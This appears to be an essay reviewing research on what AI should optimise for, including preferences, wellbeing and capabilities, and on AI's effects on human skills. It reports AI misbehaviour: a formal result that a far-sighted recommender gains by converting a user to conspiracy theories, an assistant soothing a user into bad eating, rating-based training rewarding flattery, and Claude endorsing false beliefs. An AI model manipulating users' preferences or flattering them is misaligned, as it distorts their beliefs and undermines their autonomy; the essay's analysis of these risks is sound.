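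Conditions for flourishing are close to MacAskill's waystation, and both writers take the failures of earlier utopias as a reason for humility. They disagree about whether to keep the word "utopia" and its ambition. A picture of a better society can move people in a way that a list of open options probably can't. McManus (2026), in *Utopia and the socialist imagination*, makes a similar case from the left, praising utopians who offer hope without guarantees. But the worst utopians of the last century also inspired people. Humility helps prevent a repeat only if it takes a practical form, such as elections that can remove the planners or the expiring institutions that MacAskill proposes.

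### The positions compared

| Position | What it wants enlarged | What it would keep fixed | Who decides | What it fears most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell | Satisfaction of preferences | People's power to correct machines | Everyone, through their behaviour | Machines with the wrong objective |
| Amodei | Health, knowledge and wealth | Democracy and personal freedom | Democracies, overseeing companies | Powerful AI in the wrong hands |
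| Bostrom | Healthspan, cognition and emotion | Personal identity | Each individual | Permanent loss of human potential |
| London and Heidari | Real freedom and the best lives open to people | A minimum of every basic capability | Each person, by considered values | Domination and unjustified paternalism |
| Heitzig and Potham | The goals people can reach | Protection for those with least power | People choose goals, designers choose the formula | Loss of human power |
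| Laukkonen and colleagues | Flourishing | Safety and users' consent | Users and communities | One imposed idea of the good life |
| Agar, Sandel and Nussbaum | Excellence within a human life | Some human limits | People, within those limits | Loss of goods that depend on limits |
| Vatican | Relationships and the search for truth | Embodied human nature | People, guided by moral teaching | Reduction of people to their outputs |
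| Future of Life Institute | Human potential and dignity | Human control, family and childhood | The public, democratically | Replacement of people |
| Gebru and Torres | Narrow tools with clear purposes | Accountability for present harm | Not AI companies alone | A utopia that excuses harm |
| MacAskill | Society's ability to choose well | Open options | Many groups, after reflection | Early, permanent mistakes |
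| Cave | Conditions for flourishing | Humility about plans | Society | Repeating the last century's failures |
| Extinction first | The chance of survival | Humanity's existence | Later generations, on everything else | Extinction |

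## Should AI serve what people want or what is good for them?

Most of the time, an assistant can serve both what people want and what is good for them. For example, someone who asks when the next train leaves wants the right answer and is better off with it. Researchers disagree about cases where the two differ. Russell wants machines to serve people's preferences, Laukkonen and colleagues want them to support flourishing, and London and Heidari want them to protect basic capabilities.

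### Four people

Martin lets an AI assistant choose his meals, write his messages and decide which job he should take, and he is happy with this. Rosa, a farm labourer who has always been poor, has never seen a doctor and no longer hopes to. Agnes is a nun who keeps turning down a warmer room and better food. Bob disliked conspiracy theories until a recommendation system kept showing them to him, and now he wants little else.

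| Person | Preference satisfaction | Flourishing | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Doing well | Content, but achieves little himself | Doing well if he could stop relying on the assistant |
| Rosa | Doing well | Badly off, at least in health | Badly off |
| Agnes | Doing well | Depends on the weight given to comfort and to devotion | Doing well |
| Bob | Depends on whether we ask him before or after the change | Probably worse off, since he now believes falsehoods | Much as before |

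We can distinguish Rosa's situation from Agnes's by capability but not by preference satisfaction, because Agnes could have the warmer room tomorrow and Rosa couldn't. Sen distinguishes fasting from starving in the same way. But the capability standard is a poor guide to what has happened to Bob, who can still read anything he could read before. We could say that he is less able to form his own view of the good, a capability on Nussbaum's list, but then we would have to show that the system bypassed his judgment rather than persuading him.

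Some real people depend on AI much as Martin does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some users who consulted it before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The paper doesn't treat dependence as harmful in itself, since a sailor who gives up navigating by the stars for GPS loses a skill but still goes where he wants. By that standard, Martin's dependence is harmful if his messages and decisions no longer reflect his values.

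### Wants that shrink to fit

Sen's best-known evidence on adaptive preferences comes from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did. Widows were among the most deprived people in India, and Sen argues that they had learned to expect little. Men may also complain more readily, so the survey supports his explanation but does not prove it. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about their conditions until a government programme encouraged them to think they deserved better.

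If people lower their hopes to fit what seems possible, their contentment partly reflects how much they have lowered them. Suppose Rosa has both things she hopes for, while a landowner has eight of the ten he hopes for. An AI that tried to close the gap between what people have and what they hope for would help the landowner, not Rosa.

Wants can also grow again when circumstances improve. In West Bengal, the law reserves the leadership of some randomly chosen village councils for women. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) found that after two terms with a woman leader, the gap between parents' ambitions for their sons and for their daughters was 25% smaller than in villages without a reservation. Parents' ambitions for their daughters evidently depended in part on what they had seen women do.

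Not all adaptation is suspect. Nussbaum points out that children stop wanting to fly like birds and are no worse off for it. The people in Bostrom's example of paraplegia also adapt, and their contentment seems to be good evidence that their lives are worth living. So adaptation alone can't be the problem with Rosa's contentment. For Nussbaum, the problem is that Rosa lacks health care, which everyone has a claim to. That is very plausible, but it relies on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, so the argument from adaptive preferences can't also be the main support for the list. The argument gives a strong reason not to stop at contentment, but it doesn't settle what else to aim for.

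Russell has a partial defence. His criterion is Rosa's ranking of complete futures, and she may well rank a future with a doctor higher even though she never asks to see one. A machine that understood why she doesn't ask would not mistake her resignation for indifference. The defence fails only if her ranking itself has changed, so that she would choose the future without a doctor.

### Which self to serve

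Preferences also change for reasons other than hardship. Newborns have nothing like an adult's tastes and values, and Russell thinks people absorb many of theirs by watching others. A machine therefore has to choose whether to serve the preferences a person had in 2022, the ones she will have in 2035, or some average of the two. It might also gradually change her preferences to make them easier to satisfy, much as propaganda leads people to accept whoever holds power.

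Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this worry in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Unlike an ordinary assistance game, which keeps the person's wants fixed, their model lets those wants change at every step, including as a result of the machine's actions.

Bob is their example. At first he rates a dose of conspiracy theories at −100. Once it has converted him, he rates each further dose at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, a machine that feeds him conspiracy theories for H steps and adds up his ratings gets

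−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

The total is 0 for two steps and positive for three or more, so a machine that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of tastes and cannot return to the first after changing. If the changed person would be more satisfied per step, in the long run, than the unchanged person could ever be, a machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change. The proof does not require the machine to be malicious or mistaken about what people want.

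They compare eight answers to the question of whose judgment should count:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine gains by making her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it makes her approve |
| The person at the start | She can't change her mind, or she gets something she comes to hate |
| The person she would have become without the machine | The machine can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
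| The person at each moment, with no influence on her wants allowed | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | The machine serves clickbait and can't plan |
| An ideal version of her that somebody selects | Somebody has to select it, and serving it may still change her for the worse |
| Every version of her, each of which must do at least as well as if the machine did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only choice |

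A machine that serves only the person as they are at the start can trap them in a life they hate, even though it seems safe because it gets no credit for pleasing whoever they become. Derek's greatest ambition, for example, is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. The machine will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he rates every step at −10 once he has changed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticises the last answer in the table, which Carroll and colleagues devised, arguing that doing nothing always passes its test and so would often be chosen. Carroll and colleagues had acknowledged much the same weakness.

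Current systems fall into the riskier categories. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks roughly serve the preferences a person has at each moment. Chat assistants that learn from people's ratings of finished replies come closer to serving the preferences a person has at the end, which rewards flattery.

The model also doesn't distinguish manipulation from education. Bob's ratings could be the same if he were an alcoholic and the influence were a treatment he hated at first but was later glad of. Most people would then want the machine to go ahead. The two cases differ in whether the change was good for Bob and how it came about, and neither appears in his ratings. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to determine what a machine should do from preferences alone.

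### A good assistant instead of a satisfied user

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People usually want things for reasons, so their preferences depend on their values. Someone may have no settled preference between two careers because they offer goods she can't compare, and an AI that scores both on one scale will produce a ranking she doesn't hold. The standard theory of rational choice explains how to pursue what one wants but offers almost no guidance on what is worth wanting.

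Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think AI companies misdescribe their own methods. Raters asked which reply is more helpful or more truthful are judging how well it meets a standard, not reporting what they want for their own lives. They propose making such standards explicit and aiming at the ideal of a good assistant, much as people have an idea of a good doctor. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, leaves hard choices to her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to help her harm others. The people affected would negotiate the details.

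This ideal gives a better answer in Bob's case, because a good assistant wouldn't have converted him even if it expected him to be grateful. But to avoid manipulation, an assistant has to know which influences are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clearly defined them. The ideal also doesn't settle what to do about Martin, because some people think a good assistant is a butler who handles everything, while others would prefer a coach.

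A later reply, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), goes further, arguing that evolution shaped human preferences for survival in small groups and that even coherent, widely shared preferences often lead large societies into dysfunction. It concludes that AI should aim for competence within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to local values only within those limits. Accuracy would have protected Bob, but Martin's assistant could be competent, accurate, honest and lawful while making every decision for him, so these requirements cover little of what is good for the person an AI serves.

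*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes a danger closer to Martin's, in which an AI delegate pursues someone's stated goal while gradually reducing her ability to revise it. Protecting that ability seems a sensible minimum under any of the three standards, because someone who can still change her mind can correct the AI's mistakes about her preferences and her own mistakes about what is good for her.

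### The case against paternalism

Paternalism means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good. *SIGMA* (2026) gives the usual case against it in its model specification. Users live with the consequences of decisions about their own lives, and withholding help because they supposedly can't handle it is disrespectful and "usually mistaken". An assistant should point out risks the person may have missed and then respect their choice.

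John Stuart Mill also argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that living in one's own way has value even when someone else could have planned the life better. AI strengthens the argument from error, because an assistant with hundreds of millions of users can make the same misjudgment about all of them. Its designers would also have to choose among rival ideas of the good life. Gloo's general and Christian benchmarks reflect such choices.

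Serving what people want and serving what is good for them both have practical drawbacks. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), a paper on users in distress, notes that overly restrictive answers lead people to leave or look for workarounds, while uncritical compliance abandons a duty of care.

These arguments are strong reasons not to force anything on Agnes or Rosa, but they don't count against building Rosa a clinic, which she can decline to use. We can use judgments about what is good for people to choose what to offer them, and let them decide what to accept. This removes much of the apparent conflict between serving people's wants and serving their good. Nussbaum makes capabilities rather than functionings the goal of government for much the same reason.

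The case against paternalism is weaker for Bob because the system helped to produce the choices we are supposed to respect. Leaving him alone now protects the result of that earlier interference. An assistant that talks to people every day will influence them whatever its designers intend, so the designers can't avoid the problem by promising to follow users' wishes.

*Position* proposes an optional well-being mode that would let Martin choose between a concierge who does things for him, a collaborator who thinks with him and a coach who challenges him. When the assistant disagreed with him, it would briefly explain why, citing his stated goals, and he could overrule it. *Position* concedes that defaults and labels would still steer people. Martin would presumably pick the concierge, which may be the right outcome if he understands the choice.

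Whoever controls an assistant may have interests of their own. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raised this objection to personal AI advisors that help people become who they want to be, warning that such advisors could manipulate users where power is unequal. Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that his design would rule out third-party interference if developers honoured it. That condition is doubtful when the developer earns money from the advice. The objection also applies to assistants that claim to serve preferences, since a company that can shape what people want can profit from supplying it.

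### What people would want if they knew more

An obvious compromise is to serve what people would want if they were better informed. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates this with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A only because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him.

This works well for mistakes about facts, and it respects Fred's own goal. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) applies a modest version, in which a language model helps people reflect on their values before another system learns from their answers. The idea needs refining, though, because a beginner at the piano who knew everything about music might be bored by the pieces she now enjoys. We should ask what her better-informed self would want for her as she is, not what that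 self would want to play.

Of the four people, Rosa gains most from a standard based on informed preferences, since she might want a doctor if she knew what one could do. Agnes already knows what she is refusing. Bob's informed wishes might depend on which sources he heard first and whom he had learned to trust. Martin may know everything relevant and still prefer to let the assistant decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution because they can account for changes that come from learning, but when someone's values change, the new values may be no better informed than the old.

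Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. A superintelligent AI would predict these wishes and act on those that people shared. It would first predict what people would want the AI itself to be, so it might replace this procedure with something else.

One advantage of the proposal is that the programmers don't have to write down a permanent list of values, and their own opinions count for no more than anyone else's. It also allows for moral progress. A machine that preserved the values of 1800 would have kept slavery, whereas one that predicted how people's views would develop might have predicted that they would come to reject it.

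But the result may be undefined. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases in which the prediction could go several ways, and "muddle" for wishes that contradict one another, as when you wouldn't want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't. Spread could be large. Suppose a person's reflection passes through 20 turning points, and at each one she would go the same way in 95% of reruns. A rerun would then follow the most likely path only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time, and the prediction also has to cover billions of other people. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. If enough learning turns the first into the second, it is hard to see how the scientist's wishes were the hunter-gatherer's.

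Yudkowsky foresaw much of this. He calls the gap between people's present wishes and their predicted ones "distance", and he wants distant predictions to count more as warnings than as instructions. If our remote descendants would probably love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a reason to avoid destroying all the cheesecakes, but not to fill our lives with them. He wants the AI to stop and fail visibly if the predictions become too chaotic. He also admits that the problem might be impossible or ill-defined, and that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones.

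A well-defined result could still be unwelcome. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and Yudkowsky thinks a good future is certain to contain something that horrifies us. He considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. A judge from 1800 might have rejected the abolition of slavery because of its later consequences. But without a judge, people would have to trust a prediction they can't check and may find repellent.

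His advice for ordinary life is much more cautious. Someone helping a friend should do only what the friend would readily agree to after hearing it explained, because people predict badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. He thinks other precautions suit a superintelligence, but the advice fits today's assistants well, since they also misjudge people and their makers have interests of their own. An assistant that followed it would tell Fred about box B, tell Rosa about the clinic, and accept Martin's answer, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree."

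### Evidence that could narrow the dispute

Carroll and colleagues show that people's later approval of the changes an assistant brought about can be a misleading sign that it served them well. In their example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries than when it encourages her, so she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She approves of the result, though she would have been appalled by it at the start.

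Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern among real users. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, people had adopted false beliefs that Claude endorsed, and often acted on them. Most of these people still expressed the beliefs and showed no regret. Users also gave a thumbs-up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general. Regret is therefore useful evidence that something went wrong, but a lack of regret is weak evidence that nothing did when the assistant has changed the beliefs a person would use to judge the interaction.

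Researchers could test this better by asking people in advance which changes they would welcome, then comparing those people afterwards with a randomly chosen group that had no assistant, to estimate roughly how they would have changed without it. They could ask again after a month away from the assistant, and once more after explaining how it had influenced them. If people still approved of the changes, that would be much stronger evidence than a rating at the end of a chat. It still wouldn't be proof, since a committed conspiracy theorist might pass every test except the first.

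Researchers also need to know why people's answers change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that when people's moral judgments shift over time, developers should follow the shift if it reflects rethinking and filter it out if it is random. These cases require different training methods, and researchers may not be able to tell them apart from the answers alone.

The most useful experiment for Rosa is to open the clinic and see whether she comes. If people in her position start using new options soon after they become available, their earlier silence was a poor guide to what they wanted. Martin could spend a month without his assistant and then decide whether to have it back. If he manages well without it, understands what he is giving up and still asks for it back, someone with a demanding view of flourishing could say that his life lacks achievement. No survey would refute this, but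 it would be a disagreement about values, and a developer would have little standing to settle it for him.

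## Does using AI strengthen or weaken people's own abilities?

Whether Martin would manage a month without his assistant depends on how using it has affected his abilities. His performance with the assistant is a poor measure of those abilities. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles did better with AI than they did on their own soon afterwards, so their assisted results overstated their unaided skill.

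AI may also let people do things they could never do alone. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not after they lost access to it. The researchers who studied them compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants gained no lasting ability, but they gained a capability in Sen's sense if they valued having the analysis and could count on keeping the tool.

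### Why better work can mean less learning

People learn from writing essays, and they can miss that learning when AI writes for them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) uses an economic model to describe two opposing effects. A student who uses AI as a tutor learns more from each minute of reading, because she can ask for explanations. If she has AI write the essay instead, her own work no longer improves her grade, so she has less reason to do any.

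A hypothetical example shows how AI's effects on the quality and amount of practice combine. Suppose AI explanations make each maths problem a student works through 50% more instructive. If she does all ten of her weekly problems, she learns 1.5 times as much as she would without AI. If she hands four of them to the AI, she learns only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times as much, though her homework may get full marks either way.

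AI's effect on people's abilities also depends on what they hand over to it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of the research, distinguishes offloading a task from offloading the practice that builds a skill. A history student who has AI format her footnotes loses little practice at history, but one who has it work out her argument loses a lot.

### Trials with students

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at an American college 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and most of those who used it chose ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without help, and another a week later.

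Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, where the others averaged 56%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. These gains equal 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The later gain narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some students with AI admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding them cuts the immediate gain to 0.15 standard deviations, but nobody broke the rules a week later.

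The result is in line with earlier trials. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 trials in which students learned with AI and were tested without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (margin of error 0.08 to 0.29). *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found a similar average of 0.14 for programming courses, but results varied so much across its ten studies that the true average could be negative.

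Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how the AI behaves. In the best-known trial, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with maths practice. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test after losing access. Another group, whose chatbot gave hints and held back the answer, solved 127% more practice problems. The hints largely prevented the drop in test scores, but brought no gain comparable to the improvement in practice. The students took the test in the same 90-minute session, so the trial can't show how long the loss lasted.

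Better results have come from systems built for teaching. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites a finding by Kestin and colleagues (2025) that first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time with a specialised AI tutor than in an active-learning class. In Nigeria, pupils who used Microsoft Copilot in after-school English classes with teachers guiding them gained 0.31 standard deviations, according to the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*. The Harvard students were highly motivated, and the Nigerian pupils had teachers beside them, so neither trial shows what happens when a teenager uses an ordinary chatbot at home.

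### Students left to themselves

Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 secondary-school students in one Chinese county for 30 months and compared those who started using AI with those who never did. About six months after students started, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45, but their marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 18% and 24% lower than expected in the two big entrance exams.

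These losses are very large, with the fall in monthly exam marks equal to 1.4 standard deviations, more than four times the Nigerian gain. Students chose whether to use AI, and they reported afterwards when they had started. The World Bank suggests that a shock, such as a parent leaving home to find work, might have both pushed some students towards AI and hurt their marks. Strömberg and colleagues answer that a fall of 20% in six months almost never happened to students who didn't use AI. Users and non-users also had nearly identical marks beforehand. Such shocks could explain part of the loss, but these findings make it hard to attribute all of it to them. The entrance-exam figures are less reliable, because few students had started using AI two years earlier. Across all users, the average loss in those exams was about 7%.

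American data also suggest a loss, but a smaller one. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the first three years or so after ChatGPT appeared, the time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high school students, with no detectable change among Grade 5 pupils. The difference disappeared when college students took supervised placement tests, so students had not simply become quicker at word problems.

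In those supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who used to have a 70% chance of getting one right would now have about a 64% chance. The margin of error around the 25% drop is wide, from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues also couldn't see who used AI, or link the time a student saved to that student's later mistakes.

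These losses are compatible with the gains in Contractor and Reyes's trial, where everyone spent about the same time on the task. Outside a laboratory, students often use AI to finish sooner, so they can learn more per minute with it but less in total. Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding from their trial that widespread AI use will raise learning.

### Learning on the job

Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this group averaged about 50%, compared with about 67% for the others. The programmers with AI were also not significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

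Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the programmers who used AI into six groups.

| How the programmers used AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Let it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more as they went on | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 minutes | 65% |
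| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it until they understood | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked AI only about concepts scored nearly as well on the quiz as those without AI, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who let AI write the code. But each group had only a few people, and they chose their own approach, so keener learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after the task and covered only one library. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, stresses that the programmers who learned most used AI to build understanding as well as to produce code.

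In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a larger experiment. They asked 1,174 Argentine adults to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss. Without AI, people with more education did better by 0.55 standard deviations. With AI, both groups improved and the gap shrank to 0.14. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without help. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

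Shen and Tamkin's experiment tested whether people had learned a new technique, whereas the one by Cruces and colleagues mostly tested whether people understood the problem they had just worked on. The Cruces result shows that AI users were not blindly copying, but not that they would diagnose the next problem better. It is stronger evidence about what people can do with AI, since the tool removed three-quarters of an educational gap that takes years of schooling to produce, though much of the gap returned when people no longer had the tool.

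### People who already have the skill

Experts could lose an ability they no longer use. The usual evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports on 1,443 colonoscopies these doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

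If lost skill was the cause, a few months were enough to weaken an ability that doctors had built over thousands of procedures. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists serious objections. The patients seen before and after doctors started using AI differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. Budzyń and colleagues didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure also didn't fall significantly, though it probably would have if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

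A more recent trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but the trial found no lasting change after adjustment for differences between patients.

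This trial is better evidence because it followed the same doctors for longer, but it isn't conclusive. Its margin of error includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds that an experienced doctor finds a polyp, while Budzyń and colleagues estimated a fall of 31% in the odds of finding an adenoma. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did no more than 25 procedures in the final phase. The AI also gave the experienced doctors no measurable help, so they had little reason to rely on it. A system that does most of the searching might have a very different effect.

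Some evidence suggests that AI can improve experts' own skills. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Autor and colleagues (2026), in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the experiment is carefully designed. The lawyers repeat their tasks after three months, and the raters judging the drafts don't know who used AI. Perhaps senior lawyers learn from an AI's draft because they can already tell which parts are good. Beginners may still benefit in other fields. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

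### Judgement in private life

People's judgment about their own lives is much harder to measure than exam results or polyp detection. In the largest study, Sharma and colleagues analyzed Claude conversations and rated the potential to distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions as moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software.

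In a single conversation, some people asked Claude 50 to 100 times or more what to write to a romantic interest. Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how long to wait before sending. They used its messages with few or no changes and immediately returned for the next one. This seems very unlikely to teach anyone how to talk to a partner.

But the study doesn't measure whether people's judgement gets worse. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to someone in a particular situation, so a person who lets Claude write her messages could count as disempowered even if she is still able to write them herself. They also looked only at single conversations and had no comparison group of people without AI. Among conversations that users sent in with feedback, potentially disempowering ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this could reflect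 a change in who sends feedback.

Following the same people over time would be more informative. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a paper about checking claims, describes a study lasting several weeks. AI made people more accurate while they used it, but their accuracy before getting help in each session didn't detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items declined right after they used it. Current experiments do not establish a lasting loss of skill, according to the paper.

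### Go players after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers a longer record of how AI affects human skill. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and programs far stronger than any human soon became common training tools. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that people's moves then became significantly better, and also more original.

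A Go program rated the moves, so players who copied such programs would automatically score well. The researchers therefore excluded every human move that matched the program's best choice, and the remaining moves still showed a sharp improvement. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that seeing the program's reasoning, and not just its chosen move, helped players improve.

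Neither study can prove that AI caused the improvement, since neither had a comparable group of players without it. Go is also an unusually favourable case because professionals study with AI but compete without it, so they lose games if their own ability slips. A programmer or manager who is allowed to use AI every day has no such contest to prepare for.

### What separates gains from losses

The most obvious difference is whether people ask AI for answers or for help finding them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this with fraction problems in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their best-controlled experiment, with 585 adults, some people could use GPT-5 for 11 problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the final three problems, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Among those who had GPT-5, people who said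 they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%.

The comparison between answers and hints is less convincing than it looks. People who had access to AI but said they didn't use it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who were never offered it. Not using a chatbot couldn't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though a short test at the start had found no clear difference. The same may be true of those who asked for hints. Participants also got the same pay whether or not they solved anything, so some of the drop may have come from annoyance at losing the AI. A 15-minute session is also weak evidence of a general loss of persistence.

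Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using AI avoid self-selection. Contractor and Reyes found six, which tested methods such as withholding answers, giving written guidance or requiring students to take notes. In four, the method raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. Withholding answers therefore often helps, but advice alone may not be enough.

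Effort appears to matter as much as the design of the system. In the Argentine experiment, people who relied heavily on AI wrote good replies whether or not they tried hard, but they did much better afterwards only if they had put in sustained work. In China, about 80% of AI users finished their homework faster than even the quickest students without AI, and this group accounted for most of the losses. AI users who spent as long on homework as everyone else got similar exam results. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers in their study who worked without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. These findings support having people attempt a problem before the AI helps, though a trial of that rule would be more direct evidence.

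People could more easily make good choices about using AI if they could tell when they were learning. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the real effect. Students who had been allowed it guessed 3 points, close to the real effect. Experience corrected their expectations, at least when they had just taken a test without AI, which most people at work never do.

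Most of these studies used GPT-4, GPT-4o or other models that are now well behind. Newer models could widen the gap between the two ways of using AI, because they explain more clearly but also complete more of the work without help. In the Chinese data, however, the exam loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, so students or teachers may be adapting.

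### The calculator argument

Perhaps losing some skills doesn't matter much. Few people regret losing the ability to do long division quickly, and the time that calculators saved went into more interesting mathematics. Sharma and colleagues accept a similar point about sailors who navigate by GPS. Keeping every old skill would also leave little time to learn new ones. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the evidence of deskilling from AI is thin compared with the large body of research on earlier technologies, which mostly points against deskilling.

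The argument holds for many skills. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect that remembering exact programming syntax will matter less, and they left it out of their quiz. But a calculator is almost never wrong, it is cheap enough to keep at hand, and its user decides what to calculate. When a tool lacks these features, losing the skill it replaces can be harmful.

People who use a tool that makes mistakes need to be able to find them. Suppose an AI gets 5 tasks in 100 wrong. Someone who knows the work might catch four of those errors and miss one, while someone who never learned it might catch one and miss four. A more accurate AI would reduce the number of errors both people miss. The remaining errors may soon be too few to worry about in most office work, but they may not be in drug doses or aircraft software. Shen and Tamkin's quiz concentrated on reading code and finding errors in it, the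 skills needed to supervise AI, and programmers who used AI failed to learn them. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani worries for the same reason that people who use AI as a crutch will not build the basic skills they need to use it effectively.

This also matters for Russell's proposal, because a machine built on his principles would have less reason to defer to people if relying on machines made them much worse judges.

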